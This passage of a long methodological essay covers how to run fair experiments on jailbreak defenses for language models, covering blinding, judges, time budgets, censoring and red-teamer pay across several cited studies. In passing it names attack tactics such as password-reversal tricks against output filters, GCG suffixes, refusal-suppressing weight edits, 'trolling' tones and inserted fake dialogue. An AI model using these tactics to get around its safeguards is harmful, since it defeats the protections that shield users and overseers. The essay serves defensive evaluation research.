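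Gandalf's players had more information, because the text introducing each level hinted at its defense. A player who learns that a filter searches the answers for the password can ask for the password spelled backwards, but a hint about a strict system prompt doesn't suggest such an obvious workaround. The hints could therefore explain part of the gap between the word filter and the strong system prompt.

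Even without hints, attackers can recognize a defense through ordinary use. A filter's fixed refusal message is easy to recognize, because a model trained to refuse usually words each refusal to fit the request. An output filter may cut an answer off halfway, and a second model call delays every answer, including harmless ones. An attacker who gets the same sentence three times in a row can conclude that a filter is running and start looking for the words that trigger it.

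Researchers can remove some of these clues by using one refusal message in every arm, showing answers only once they are complete, and making every arm equally slow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues set a minimum response time of six seconds when people rated the trustworthiness of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and a baseline model, so that differences in speed would not affect the ratings. But such measures also change the product. If a company's filter normally returns a recognizable message, hiding it takes away information that real attackers would use.

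To check whether blinding worked, researchers can ask attackers which arm they think they are in. For each arm, they subtract the share who guess wrong from the share who guess right, counting "don't know" as neither. A score near 0 in both arms means people are guessing at random, and a score of 1 in both means everyone knows their arm. If everyone in both arms says "defended", the score is 1 in the defended arm and −1 in the other, so a report needs to give both scores.

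Attackers' own results can distort these guesses. Suppose they break the undefended model 75 percent of the time and the defended one 22.5 percent, and have no other clue, such as a message or delay, to which arm they are in. Those who succeed will guess "undefended" and those who fail will guess "defended". The guesses are then right 75 percent of the time in the undefended arm and 77.5 percent in the defended arm, for scores of 0.50 and 0.55. It is better to ask early, before most attackers have broken anything, and to ask for their reasons. Researchers can also test whether people outside the study can tell the two arms' refusals apart.

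### When attackers should know about the defense

Real attackers often know which defenses they face, because companies describe them publicly and users share what they learn. If the attackers in an experiment don't know about a filter that every serious attacker has read about, the experiment measures how well the filter stops uninformed people. A defense can also work partly by discouraging attackers who know about it from trying.

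Researchers can keep the arms comparable by describing the defense in full to all attackers and telling them, truthfully, that half of them will face it. But attackers in the undefended arm may then waste time trying to evade a defense that isn't there, which makes the defense look less useful than it is. To measure how knowing about the defense affects attackers, researchers have to vary that knowledge separately from the defense itself.

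In the Tularosa study, professional red-teamers attacked a computer network defended with decoys, which are fake machines that respond to scans almost exactly like real ones but that nobody can break into. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports how the attacks went.

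Each participant spent a day alone attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Some of the networks also contained 50 decoys. Independently of that, some participants read an extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network." The four combinations made up the four arms. (The 2021 paper states at one point that the sentence went to everyone with decoys, but this contradicts the rest of its description and is probably a slip.)

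The analysis covers 123 of the 139 participants. The team excluded the first session of five people because of problems with the data, a session of ten that started late, and one person who did not meet the selection criteria. The table gives two of the many outcomes. EternalBlue is a well-known method of breaking into Windows machines, and the team deliberately left several real machines vulnerable to it.

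| Arm | People | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | Successful break-ins reported by the attacker, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys significantly reduced both outcomes. The warning had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys, although some people clearly took it seriously. One of them reported that the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on dead ends. With about 30 people per arm and results that varied widely between people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the warning.

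Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. The people who had both decoys and a warning did make the least progress on both measures. But that could happen simply because two obstacles are worse than one. To find out whether knowledge strengthens the decoys, we need to compare the decoys' effect among people who were told with their effect among people who weren't, and here the two outcomes disagree. Decoys cut EternalBlue attacks by 25 percent among people who weren't told and by 77 percent among those who were. They cut reported break-ins by 73 percent among people who weren't told and by only 60 percent among those who were. (The published averages are also not entirely consistent: the paper gives 1.4 break-ins for the two decoy arms combined, which is lower than the figure for either one.)

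The warning did change how people dealt with the decoys. Those who were warned touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't, apparently because they went looking for the deception. They were then less likely to mistake a decoy for a real machine. Eleven of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of those who weren't warned. People facing decoys without a warning tended to repeat attacks that could not work. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages from the EternalBlue exploit, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other arms.

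The wording of a warning probably matters too. According to a summary of the pilot studies published by USENIX, a computing association, red-teamers who knew specifically about decoys became more cautious but no better at identifying them. They avoided Windows XP machines and concentrated on Windows 7 machines, although both kinds included real machines and decoys.

Tularosa also included something close to a test of blinding. Participants were asked whether they believed there was deception on the network, and two raters scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without, a statistically significant difference. The difference between people who had read the warning (3.21) and the rest (2.58) was not significant. Attackers' experience on the network therefore seems to have influenced their beliefs more than the instructions did.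 However, this comparison appears to cover only about 65 people, and a day of failed attacks is itself a reason to suspect deception. All participants also knew from their contract that the exercise would measure how well defensive software worked.

Assignment was only partly random. When possible, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues assigned everyone in a session to the same arm so that participants wouldn't learn about other conditions. They also had a proctor in the room and made participants sign nondisclosure agreements. But with only 17 sessions, anything unusual about one session could affect a large part of an arm, and the published tests treat the participants as independent.

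### OpenAI's anonymized comparisons

OpenAI blinds red-teamers by having them attack several unnamed models at once. The red-teamer writes a prompt, sees the models' replies side by side and rates how safe they are. The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), a safety report published with the model, describes such a test of GPT-4o, o1 and a nearly finished o3-mini. OpenAI had run a similar test for o1. The attackers, other red-teamers and an outside data-labeling company rated the replies. The results cover only conversations in which at least one reply seemed unsafe.

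| Comparison | Rated by the attacker | Rated by other red-teamers | Rated by the outside company |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 safer than GPT-4o | 71.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini safer than GPT-4o | 73.3% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini safer than o1 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

The percentages come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives every competitor a strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at

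s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Any two rows therefore determine the third. The attackers' ratings give odds of 2.55 to 1 for o1 against GPT-4o and 1.08 to 1 for o3-mini against o1. Multiplying these gives 2.75 to 1 for o3-mini against GPT-4o, which is the 73.3 percent in the table, so that figure adds no separate evidence.

The models remained distinguishable with their names removed. GPT-4o refused 34 percent of the queries, o3-mini 56 percent and o1 63.5 percent, so a red-teamer who had used these models before might well have recognized them.

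A side-by-side comparison is also narrower than an experiment with separate arms. Every model gets the same prompt, so the attacker cannot concentrate on one model's weaknesses, and the results do not show how long each model would take to break. OpenAI also made the nearly finished o3-mini available on Gray Swan Arena, a public jailbreaking site, where users' average attack success rate was 3.6 percent against o3-mini, 4.0 percent against GPT-4o and 1.9 percent against o1. O3-mini looked about as safe as o1 in the anonymized comparison but about as easy to break as GPT-4o in the arena. The arena had a different mix of topics and an automated judge, either of which could explain the difference.

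In April 2025, OpenAI ran a similar test with prompts that included images. Red-teamers picked the least safe of the replies from GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini. They tended to see o3 and o4-mini as safer than o1, and all three as safer than GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks. They rated gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 in 65.1 percent of comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 63.7 to 66.5). OpenAI calls the effect large, but it measured the size by comparing 65.1 percent with 34.9 percent, which is o3's share of the same comparisons. The result for gpt-5-thinking is 15 points above an even split.

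The interval is as narrow as one from about 4,500 independent ratings. If it was calculated as though the ratings were independent, it understates how much the result might change with a different group of 25 red-teamers. OpenAI attributes the preference to the level of detail in the replies and to training that teaches gpt-5-thinking to give a safe partial answer where older models would refuse outright. These differences in the replies could also help a red-teamer tell which model is which.

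### Who decides whether an attack worked

In the o3-mini test, the result differed by about 10 points depending on who judged the replies. The attackers rated the newer models safer than GPT-4o in about 72 to 73 percent of comparisons, and the other raters did so in about 82 to 83 percent. The attackers may have judged replies by whether they got what they wanted, or they may have been less consistent, since random errors pull such percentages toward 50.

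Random errors also shrink a difference in break rates. Suppose a judge recognizes 80 percent of real breaks and wrongly counts 5 percent of failed attacks as breaks. If the true break rates are 30 and 10 percent, the judge reports

0.8 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 27.5 percent

0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 12.5 percent

The judge's errors reduce the measured effect of the defense from 20 points to 15. In general, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by the difference between two rates: the share of real breaks that the judge recognizes and the share of failed attacks wrongly counted as breaks. Here that difference is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

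Errors that depend on the arm are worse, because they can make a useless defense appear to work. Suppose both models have a true break rate of 20 percent, and the judge reports 20 percent for the undefended model. If the judge trusts the defended model more and recognizes only 60 percent of its breaks, while never counting a failed attack as a break, the reported rate for that model is 12 percent. The defense then appears to prevent 40 percent of breaks, although it prevents none. Blinding the judge is meant to prevent this kind of error.

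In DeepMind's test of its chatbot Sparrow, the attackers judged their own success. Glaese and colleagues gave each paid participant one rule, such as not to offer financial advice, and asked them to lead Sparrow into breaking it and then rate whether it had. Sparrow broke the rule in 8 percent of these conversations. Models with additional training, including Sparrow, broke rules less often than the baseline, a language model guided only by a written prompt.

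Participants attacked the models in rotation, so differences in how strict they were affected every model roughly equally and largely canceled out. Rotation does not help if a participant is more lenient toward one model, for example because its answers are more polite.

The team left out conversations that participants marked "unsure", which can matter when violations are rare. In an invented example, 7 of 100 conversations violate the rule, 80 follow it and 13 are unclear. The violation rate is 8 percent if the unclear ones are left out and 20 percent if they are counted as violations. Leaving them out also favors the defended arm if the defense makes answers vaguer. When training their filters, Ziegler and colleagues took the more cautious approach of treating every "unsure" passage as if it described an injury.

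Independent judges often disagree, so using them doesn't remove the difficulty. In a separate experiment, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with the baseline model and had two new raters judge each one. When the raters checked for violations of specific harm rules, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a single general rule against harmful statements, it was 0.37. Precise rules help, but agreement was still only moderate.

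### How the definition of success changes the verdict

Using an automated judge removes a human judge's preference for one arm, but the verdict still depends on how the judge defines success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators from the research literature to the same model answers. The answers came from two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under two automated attacks. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of text to a harmful request. One of the researchers also labeled the 1,040 GCG answers by hand.

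| Judge | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier rates Llama-3 as the safer model, and OpenAI's Moderation tool rates it as the less safe one. By the researcher's labels, the two models hardly differ. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 answers that the researcher labeled as failures, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The Moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the researcher considered harmless. Nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the tool reacted to mentions of bombs in them.

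Neither tool had access to the model's identity, yet both made errors that depended on the model. The same can happen in an experiment on defenses if one arm's refusals repeat the dangerous request and the other's don't. A filter's fixed refusal message also reveals the arm to human judges. Researchers can automatically count those messages as failed attacks and have people judge only the remaining answers, with names and other signs of the arm removed.

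The eight evaluators unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and unanimously accepted 10. But 39 of the 48 successes that the researcher found were among the 112 answers on which the evaluators disagreed. A good defense allows few successful attacks, so a handful of disputed answers can decide the comparison. The choice of judge mattered less when the difference was very large. Every evaluator found that the study's other attack, which alters the model itself to suppress refusals, worked far better than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator.

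Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Their hand labels come from one person, so they are not definitive. That person required realistic harm before counting fake news as a success, but counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they would not work. Another researcher could reasonably use a different standard. A comparison of defenses needs a standard that is set before anyone sees the results and applied in the same way to every arm.

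### Keeping analysts from favoring an arm

After answers are scored, analysts still have to choose which scores count as successful attacks. One of the evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested rated answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6 percent when a 3 or higher counted as a success, and 1.3 percent when only a 5 did. An analyst who can see both results for each arm may prefer the cutoff that shows a clearer defense effect.

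Tularosa shows how many such choices a rich dataset creates. People facing decoys averaged 8,734 keystrokes, compared with 10,564 for the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Before calculating it, experts removed 16 people whose keystroke counts seemed too low because of recording errors. The removals may well have been right, but they could determine whether a difference this close to the threshold is significant, so whoever makes them should not know which arm each person was in.

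Analysts who know which group is which can also more easily interpret results to fit their hypothesis. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that people who had read the warning touched a decoy sooner. They considered that the warning might have made the decoys worse at delaying attackers, or that it might have sent people hunting for the deception. They chose the explanation that fit their hypothesis, citing their other results. If the warned group had been slower, they could have counted that as support too. Analysts can avoid this by writing down in advance which direction would count for the defense and which against it.

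Calling the arms A and B during the analysis helps only a little, because the arm with fewer breaks is probably the defended one. A colleague can blind the analyst more reliably by shuffling the arm labels among the attackers before handing over the data. The analyst then sees the real dropouts, odd values and unclear verdicts, but any difference between the arms is due to chance. Once the analyst has settled the exclusions, cutoffs and calculations, the colleague restores the true labels and runs the same analysis.

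## Time budgets, instructions and pay

Even when attackers are randomly assigned, those in one arm can put in more effort than those in the other. Gandalf's players, for example, may have put in unequal effort when they gave up on its harder levels. A time budget is meant to equalize effort by fixing each attacker's working time in advance. Redwood did something similar by allotting equal working time to each of its four filters.

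A time budget also cuts some attacks short. If an attacker has not broken the model after two hours, the researchers know only that this person would need more than two hours, if they could break it at all. Statisticians call such a time censored. If an analyst drops the censored attacks, only those that succeeded within the budget remain, and their average time is a poor measure of how well the defense held up.

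### Three ways to measure the outcome

The simplest outcome measure is the share of attackers who break the defense by the deadline. It requires no assumption about how breaks are spread over time, but it counts a break in the first minute the same as one in the last.

Researchers can instead average the time to success, cut off at the deadline. Each attacker contributes either their time to success or the time limit, whichever is shorter, so someone who fails in a two-hour session counts as two hours. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend this measure for clinical trials. It equals the area under the survival curve, which shows the share of attackers who have not yet succeeded, from the start to the deadline. The measure is valid however the times are distributed, but it depends on the deadline, so the report has to state which deadline was used.

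The hazard ratio, the usual measure in medicine, is one arm's hazard divided by the other's. The hazard is the rate at which attackers break the model at a given moment, counting only those who have not broken it yet. A single number makes sense only if the ratio stays roughly constant, which is called the proportional hazards assumption. Royston and Parmar warn that when this assumption fails, the estimate depends on how long the trial lasted.

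The time budget can determine which defense looks better. Suppose that 30 percent of attackers break defense X within an hour and no others do within ten hours, while 10 percent break defense Y within an hour and 60 percent within ten. Y looks better in a one-hour test, and X looks better in a ten-hour test. This could happen if X has one flaw that some people spot quickly, while Y has weaknesses that attackers might find only after hours of trying.

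| Budget | X broken | Y broken | Average time, X | Average time, Y | Hazard ratio, Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 10% | 0.85 hours | 0.95 hours | 0.3 |
| 6 hours | 30% | 38% | 4.35 hours | 4.76 hours | 1.1 |
| 10 hours | 30% | 60% | 7.15 hours | 6.80 hours | 2.0 |

Y looks better on every measure after one hour, and X does after ten. With a six-hour budget, the result depends on the measure. More people have broken Y, but Y has lasted longer on average because its breaks came later. As the budget grows, the hazard ratio goes from 0.3 to 2.0, although neither defense has changed. None of these ratios describes the whole ten hours, since Y's hazard is about a third of X's in the first hour and X's hazard is zero after that.

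The right time budget depends on the attackers a developer is worried about. One hour is reasonable for bored users, but far too short for someone who would spend weeks on a universal jailbreak. If researchers are unsure, a longer budget is more informative, because they can approximate the one-hour result from ten-hour data but not the reverse. The match isn't exact, since people who know they have ten hours may spend the first one exploring. As with other cutoffs, researchers need to choose the main deadline before the study starts.

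### Why hazard ratios drift

The hazard ratio can mislead even when a defense protects equally well against all attackers. Suppose half of the attackers are experts, who have a 60 percent chance of breaking the undefended model in any hour of trying, and half are novices, who have a 10 percent chance. The defense halves these chances to 30 and 5 percent. The table shows the chance of a break in each hour among attackers who have not yet succeeded when that hour begins.

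| Hour | Undefended | Defended | Ratio | Experts among those left, undefended | Experts among those left, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 13.8% | 0.76 | 16% | 35% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 0.90 | 4% | 23% |

The defense seems to wear off, although it halves every individual's chance in every hour. The ratio rises because experts succeed early and leave the comparison, and they leave faster when there is no defense. By the fifth hour, almost everyone left in the undefended arm is a novice. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) shows the same drift in invented breast cancer trials. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an argument by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán that in more extreme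 cases the ratio can cross 1, so that a treatment with a constant effect appears to reverse.

The share of attackers who succeed by a deadline avoids this problem because it counts everyone who was assigned. In the example, 70 percent break the undefended model within five hours and 53 percent break the defended one. Dumas and Stensrud recommend differences of this kind for the same reason. The success rate at a fixed deadline is probably the best main outcome for comparing defenses, with the full curves published beside it.

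### Attackers who leave early

A fixed time budget does not help if attackers quit before it ends. Censoring at the deadline is harmless because the deadline does not depend on how an attack is going. But attackers usually quit because the attack is going badly, which is more likely against a strong defense.

Suppose 100 people attack a defended model. After half an hour, 40 leave without having succeeded, and 30 of the remaining 60 then succeed by the deadline. The success rate for the full time budget would be 30 percent if everyone who left would have failed, and 70 percent if they all would have succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, gives 50 percent because it assumes that those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If 60 percent of attackers break the undefended model and none of them leave early, the defense could have done anything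 from lowering the success rate by 30 percentage points to raising it by 10.

No statistical method can recover what participants who left early would have done, so it is better to keep people for the whole session. Researchers can pay for the full session whatever happens and ask participants to continue until time runs out. If some still leave, researchers can report how many left each arm and the two extreme results, as in this example.

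### What the clock counts

A two-hour time budget can mean two hours of elapsed time, including breaks, or two hours of active work. These can differ greatly when people work from home over several days. For Anthropic's prototype bounty, Sharma and colleagues estimated active effort by dividing usage logs into time buckets of fixed length, then checked the estimate against the hours participants reported in a survey. These logs can miss time that attackers spend planning on paper.

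Limiting attackers by elapsed time can favor the arm with the slower model, because they can make fewer attempts against it. If an attacker takes a minute to write each prompt, and the undefended model answers in 10 seconds while the defended one takes 40, the attacker can send about 103 prompts to the first and 72 to the second in two hours. The delay should count as part of the protection if the released product will be equally slow, but it exaggerates the defense's effect if it comes from a clumsy test setup.

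Researchers could instead give every attacker the same number of prompts. But attackers would then have reason to think longer about each one, and a defense that wears people out by refusing repeatedly would lose that advantage. A prompt limit suits a product that locks accounts after repeated violations. For most other products, active time better reflects the effort an attack takes. Researchers who also log prompts can analyze the results by either measure.

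*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures the attack budget in strategies. The attackers were language models that tried to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks, with up to ten strategies per task and ten messages per strategy. An agent that withstood all ten strategies counted as censored. The paper summarizes the results with a version of the cut-off average in which a success on the first strategy scores 10, one on the tenth scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The budget made some difference here too. Increasing it from five strategies to ten raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average from 28.0 to 32.3 out of 100 on a scale of how fully it carried out the harmful tasks.

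### Scale AI's multi-turn jailbreak study

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defense's measured robustness depends on who attacks it and under what limits. The team, mostly from the data company Scale AI, asked experienced red-teamers to attack four research defenses built on Llama 3 8B, a small model by Meta. Two of the defenses, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model to withstand tampering with its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to stop partway through a harmful answer.

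The red-teamers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request, with no limit on messages. If the first attacker got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another attacker tried, so up to three people could work on one request. GPT-4o then checked the successes that reviewers had approved and rejected 6 to 12 percent of them.

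| Defense | Human attackers | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 |

Human red-teamers broke LAT and CYGNET on more than 70 percent of requests, while no single automated attack succeeded on more than 6 percent. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. These are old defenses on an old model, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. But the results show that a near-zero success rate under the automated attacks of the time did not mean a defense would hold up against people.

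Li and colleagues caution against treating the gap as a measure of how much better people are than programs, because several other things differed:

- The automated attacks sent a single message, while about 92 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one.
- People had 30 minutes each, whereas the programs stopped after a set number of steps or amount of computing.
- A request counted as broken if any of up to three people succeeded, and people could also vary a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.
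- Two of the six automated attacks used the model's internal weights, which no person could see.

The number of tries matters a great deal. Against DERTA, the best automated attack succeeded on 35 percent of requests, but at least one of the six attacks succeeded on 68 percent, so pooling them nearly doubled the success rate without improving any of them. The number of messages may matter as much. In the study by Talokar and colleagues, the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16.0 when the agent received a single harmful request, about half the score when the automated attacker used several messages, though that attacker also had ten strategies. To find out what being human adds, researchers would have to give people and programs the same number of messages and tries, and judge them the same way.

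The average times in the last column of the table are censored, because they leave out every failure and the 30-minute limit holds them all down. RR withstood the most attacks, yet its successful attackers needed less time than those who beat LAT or CYGNET. Li and colleagues conclude that a lower success rate does not necessarily go with longer or shorter attack times. However, counting each unbroken request as 30 minutes gives averages of 21.7 minutes for RR, 20.5 for CYGNET, 20.4 for LAT and 14.7 for DERTA, so the time rises as the attack success rate falls. This correction is rough, because it treats each request as one 30-minute attempt when some had two or three.

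In another part of the study, the red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had removed from a model. They had no training in biosecurity and found it hard to succeed within the half-hour limit, so the team dropped the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, an average of about five and a half hours for each of the 43 questions. The red-teamers could also choose which questions to work on. Li and colleagues therefore warn against comparing this success rate with the others.

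The ranking of the four defenses is also not a randomized result. At least six people attacked each one, but the group changed, and some people worked on several defenses. One red-teamer described finding that asking for a "trolling" tone worked against LAT, but only after finishing work on CYGNET. Another said that inserting fake dialogue had worked on DERTA, and that this was presumably why it was no longer allowed. If the team did ban a successful tactic partway through, attackers had fewer tactics to use against the later defenses.

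### Identical instructions

Attackers learn from their instructions what to look for, which tactics to try and what counts as success. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a general request to make the AI behave badly to detailed lists of harms, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

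To measure how much the wording of instructions matters, the team took the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the general category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed asked for directions for making the poison ricin. The team generated 100 attacks from each version and ran each attack against five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

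One language model, rather than human red-teamers, wrote and refined all of the attacks in the main experiment, and another model judged the answers. The success rates below are averages over all five target models.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No examples / examples given | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| No definition of harm / definition given | 18.7% / 15.1% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
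| General / intermediate / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

If researchers gave examples to the undefended arm but not the defended one, a gap like the one in the first row could make a useless defense seem to prevent a third of successful attacks. But the experiment doesn't prove that examples cause that gap. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so those comparisons are between a few texts that differ in many ways.

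In the randomized part, the effect of wording depended on the model. Attacks on GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, succeeded 13.9 percent of the time with general instructions about physical harm, and about 5 percent of the time when the instructions named loss of life or ricin. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best on average across all the models. Using the same instructions in both arms makes a comparison fair, but the measured effect of the defense may hold only for those instructions.

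Human attackers may respond differently because they skim instructions, ask colleagues what was meant and fall back on habits, none of which a model does in the same way. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run such studies with people, not as a replacement for them. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that any difference in wording could matter.

Even identical instructions can help one arm more than the other. If they include an example attack that works only on the undefended model, attackers in that arm start with a working method, while those facing the defended model waste time on one that fails. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking their examples from a model that isn't in the study.

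### Identical pay rules

Walter's (2026) doctoral dissertation in economics, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, reports two randomized experiments on how to pay human red-teamers. A common complaint about large exercises is that many people find the same flaw, so Walter tested whether a bonus for novelty would lead them to find different ones.

The two experiments recruited 521 and 554 participants online, in April and July 2025. Each participant had three chats with the same lightly guarded model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and tried to make it produce harassing text. An automated tool scored each answer for harassment from 0 to 1. A second score measured novelty as the distance in meaning between an answer and the most similar earlier one from the same group. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus proportional to it. The treatment group saw both scores and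 earned a bonus that depended on their product.

Multiplying by a novelty score below 1 also lowers pay, which could discourage people regardless of what they think of novelty. Walter therefore ran the experiment twice. In April, the novelty multiplier ranged from 0 to 1, so the treatment group could earn at most as much as the control group for the same harassment. In July, it ranged from 1 to 2, so the treatment group earned at least as much as the control group for the same harassment.

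| Average score | April, control | April, novelty bonus | July, control | July, novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The novelty bonus reduced harassment scores by 28 percent in April (p = 0.005) and 22 percent in July (p = 0.016), but hardly changed novelty. The fall in the combined score, the main outcome, is less certain. Walter had predicted a rise, so a two-sided test is fair, and it gives p = 0.050 for April and 0.074 for July.

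Lower effort does not seem to explain the fall in harassment. In April, the treatment group sent slightly fewer messages per chat (8.5 compared with 9.3), but in July, when its bonuses were more generous, the two groups sent nearly the same number and harassment still fell. Walter thinks pursuing two goals at once was too demanding. The groups also saw different scores on screen, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the pay from the effect of the extra information.

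Walter also found that, among answers that passed a minimum harassment score, novelty was usually higher in the treatment group, and interprets this as a sign that the bonus did coordinate the search. That comparison is weaker because the bonus affected which answers passed. The people who still produced harassing answers under the harder rule may have been better at the task.

Changing the bonus rule and score display lowered harassment by about a quarter on the same model. If the two arms of a defense experiment had differed in this way, the difference in harassment would have looked like an effect of the defense.

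Adding a bonus may matter less than changing what it rewards. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with AI help, compared a pilot that paid bonuses for correct answers with one that didn't. On mathematics questions, average accuracy was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations were slightly longer. The team had worried that bonuses would tempt people to look up answers elsewhere, but saw no evidence of it.

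Paying both arms by the same rule can still create unequal incentives. If a break earns $100, and 75 percent of attackers break the undefended model but only 22.5 percent break the defended one, the average bonus is $75 in one arm and $22.50 in the other. Attackers who notice that their chances are poor may stop trying. Criminals also give up on unprofitable targets, so a company worried about profit-seeking attackers may want the experiment to include this effect. A company worried about attackers who persist regardless of reward could pay mostly by the hour and keep the bonus small. It could also follow Walter and repeat the experiment with a larger bonus in the defended arm, to see whether the defense still reduces breaks by as much.

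## How many attackers are needed, and how to analyze the results

The number of prompts is a poor guide to how many attackers an experiment needs, because attacks by the same person tend to have similar results. Someone who breaks a model on the first task will probably break it on the second too, so the second result adds less information than a result from a new person would.

### Counting attackers instead of attacks

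Suppose that each attacker makes m attacks on one arm, that every result has variance σ², and that results from the same attacker have an intraclass correlation of ρ. Adding up one person's results gives m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

variance = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the variance is larger than it would be if every attack came from a different person. Dividing the number of attacks by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative. As m grows, each person's contribution to the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1 nobody can provide more information than ten independent attacks would.

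*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) applies this formula to medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations are between 0 and 0.20. But those are correlations between different people in the same group, and attacks by a single person could easily be more strongly correlated.

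*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports that roughly a third of players in one contest solved all 11 challenges, while many solved very few. If each of the other players had a 30 percent chance of solving any given challenge, the intraclass correlation among a player's results would be about 0.44. Paid attackers would probably vary less, since some contestants may have solved few challenges because they quit early.

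Prompts within one session are even less independent than separate attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition requires a different person to start from scratch.

In public contests, attempts far outnumber attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, or about 21,000 attempts per model. Most models faced only 130 to 160 people, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That 17-fold gap probably reflects a real difference, but much smaller gaps could depend on which experts spent time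 on which model. The organizers hid the models' names and effectively randomized which model each participant saw first, but participants could switch models at any time.

### Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from a reported 324 crowdworkers, though the public data has only 319 participant IDs. The workers attacked four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). Two of the types used a preference model, which scores how helpful and harmless an answer is.

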